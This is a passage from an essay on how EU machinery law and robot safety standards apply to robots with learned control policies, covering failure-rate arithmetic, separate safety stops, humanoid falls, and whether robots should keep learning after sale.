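*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the Commission to add technical requirements for some learned safety systems in machines to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will be equivalent to the requirements that the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would otherwise have imposed. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* states that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

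The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Monitoring and reporting could eventually produce the counts of accidents and near misses that many robot-learning papers leave out. But the requirements may arrive up to a year and a half after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

### Dangerous failures per hour

The regulation sets objectives and leaves most of the numbers to technical standards. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including its tools, fences and sensors. The new edition also includes earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, such as limits on contact force.

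Following a standard helps a manufacturer prove compliance with the law only after the Commission has formally cited that standard. In April 2026, the Machinery Expert Group was still waiting for the first decision citing standards under the new regulation.

Robot standards express the reliability of a safety function in dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect anyone, for example when a worn relay no longer cuts the power. An injury occurs only if somebody is also in the way. A common requirement for robots is performance level d, which corresponds to between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million.

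Testing alone can hardly establish such a rate. If dangerous failures happen independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is

$$\Pr(\text{no failures})=e^{-\lambda n}$$

This chance falls to 5% when $\lambda n$ is about 3. After $n$ hours without a failure, the test therefore supports, at 95% confidence, only the claim that

$$\lambda<\frac{3}{n}$$

To show a failure rate below one per million hours, the test needs about 3 million hours without a failure. Running day and night, one robot would take 342 years and a hundred robots would take nearly three and a half. A single failure would raise the required time to about 4.7 million hours.

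Physical Intelligence's robot made espresso for 13 hours. Even if nothing dangerous happened in that time, the run supports only an upper bound of 0.23 dangerous events per hour, which is about 230,000 times the limit.

Engineers calculate these rates for relays and sensors. Suppose a stop circuit has two channels, either of which can cut the power, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. An automatic test finds a broken channel within an hour and stops the machine. Both channels fail independently within the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If 2% of a channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as overheating, that adds one failure of both channels every 5 million hours. The shared cause accounts for nearly all the remaining risk, but the circuit still meets level d.

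The same calculation doesn't work for a learned policy, because its mistakes don't come mainly from parts that wear out at a known rate. If a network fails to recognise a hand in a grey glove, a second copy will fail on the same image. Two networks with different training may still share the error, just as SPiDR's simulators could all leave out the same cable. Standards deal with errors in conventional software mainly by controlling how engineers specify, write and test it. But nobody writes a network's individual rules, so a reviewer can't check them line by line.

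### Separate stops and sensors

Manufacturers surround the policy with conventional protection that it cannot switch off, so they do not have to prove that the policy is reliable. A laser scanner detects a person, a safety controller checks the signal, and a stop circuit halts the motors whatever the policy commands.

Suppose that once every 100 hours, the policy makes a movement that would hurt somebody if nothing stopped it. The protective system breaks down once every 2 million hours, and a daily test finds the fault. The system is then out of order for about 6 millionths of the time, so a dangerous movement happens while it is broken about once every 17 million hours. The arrangement works even though the policy alone falls far short of safety engineering standards.

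The scanner protects people only if it detects them and the robot stops in time. Engineers usually assume that a person walks towards the machine at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot needs half a second to detect the person and stop, the scanner has to react while the person is still at least 0.8 metres from anything the robot can reach. Engineers then add a margin for a hand that reaches past the detection line.

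Separate protection also has legal advantages. Person-detection devices and safety controllers are on a list with less strict rules, so their manufacturers may assess them without a notified body if they fully apply cited standards that cover every relevant requirement. The robot maker can then buy components with known failure rates and change its learned policy without redesigning the components, as long as the changes don't create hazards they weren't meant to handle.

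A safety filter, which corrects a policy's commands before the robot carries them out, could fill the same role. The filter, its sensors and its computer would all have to meet the required reliability. A mathematical proof that the filter's formula keeps the robot away from a wall doesn't cover sensor faults, such as a frozen camera image.

### When stopping makes a robot fall

Cutting the power to a robot arm bolted to the floor is usually safe because brakes hold its joints. A humanoid has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so it may collapse when the power goes off.

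If a stiff humanoid 1.7 metres tall tips over, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. For a 70-kilogram robot with its mass spread evenly, the fall releases nearly 600 joules. A limp robot crumples and may land less hard, but it can still injure someone beside it. The scanner in the earlier example would also have to allow for the fall. Adding the robot's full height to the 0.8 metres gives 2.5 metres of clear floor on every side.

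The regulation's requirements are difficult to combine in a two-legged robot. An emergency stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. A loss of power must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the machine must be stable enough not to fall over. A robot with a wheeled base can meet all of these requirements much more easily.

Engineers distinguish three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Category 2 halts the machine but leaves the power on. With a Category 1 stop, a humanoid could kneel, sit down or hold on to a support before its motors switch off.

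But the robot then needs a working controller to kneel, just when the robot may be faulty. If that controller is a learned policy, the stop depends on the component it was meant to guard against. The policy may also have become a safety function, which would again raise the question of whether it needs outside assessment. A simple, separately tested kneeling routine would be easier to justify, though it would still need a working battery and have to work from almost any posture, including halfway through a step on a wet floor.

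ISO 10218 was written mainly for robots that stay upright without power. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is being developed for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, whether they walk or roll. Until it is ready, makers of humanoids have to justify their own solutions to these problems in the risk assessment.

### Digit and Halos

Agility Robotics' two-legged robot Digit has been moving plastic totes in a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO since 2024. In November 2025, Agility announced that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes there. For safety, Agility keeps people out of the area where the robot works. In 2025 it also described a Category 1 stop, a safety controller, and emergency stop buttons on both the robot and its handheld control unit.

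Digit therefore works in the same building as people but not beside them. This is sensible because a fence protects people whether the robot misjudges a grasp or falls over. The number of totes is evidence that Digit is useful, but not that it would be safe without the separation. It also doesn't measure how often Digit fell or stopped unexpectedly.

Chip makers are trying to supply more of the protection ready-made. Nvidia introduced its Halos safety system for automated driving, then presented a version for robots in June 2026. Halos combines computing hardware, software and an inspection programme for companies that build products with them. It could save robot makers work, especially in detecting faults in the computer that runs a policy.

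A reliable computer can still run a policy that makes bad decisions. Nvidia's inspection also wouldn't replace assessment by a notified body. The Machinery Regulation bars a notified body from being the designer or supplier of the products it assesses, so a company that sells a robot's safety components could hardly approve them itself.

### Should robots go on learning after sale?

The case for continued learning is that robots and their surroundings change. A frozen policy can't adapt to the kind of wear that spoiled Ibarz and colleagues' grasping policies and gaits. Robots at work also encounter objects and layouts that were absent from the laboratory, and a manufacturer that ignores this experience may leave a known fault in place.

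However, new learning can make a robot worse, as it did for the arm used by Josifovski and colleagues and for the robot that used RL Token to practise plugging in a charger. An inspector who had approved the old policy would still know little about the new one.

The failure-rate arithmetic strengthens this objection. If 1,000 robots run day and night with the same frozen policy, they collect 3 million hours in about 18 weeks. If the manufacturer replaces the policy every week, each version collects only 168,000 hours. Even without a failure, that is only enough to show a failure rate below about 18 per million hours. If every robot learns separately, each weekly version runs for only 168 hours, enough to show a rate below about 18 per thousand hours. Results from similar versions can add some evidence, but only if engineers can justify treating them as similar.

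A robot can still change its behaviour after its network is frozen if, like Shi and colleagues' robot, it adapts using a memory of recent attempts. For safety, it therefore makes more sense to ask whether the behaviour can change than whether the parameters can.

A compromise is to collect experience continuously but release improvements in batches. The robots work with a fixed policy, the manufacturer trains a new one on the data they collect, and engineers test it before any robot uses it. Physical Intelligence's RECAP already separates practice from training in this way. The regulation allows such updates if the manufacturer planned for them, and the manufacturer can withdraw a bad version.

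I think this is clearly the better choice for an arm behind a certified scanner and stop. The task policy can improve every few weeks while the protection stays fixed, and most of the safety evidence remains valid. But the robot can't adapt quickly, so one with a newly worn gripper might have to slow down or wait for maintenance until the next release.

The compromise is less convincing for a humanoid that works close enough to people to fall on them. Its balance control is harder to separate from the functions that protect them, and every new walking policy may change how it falls.
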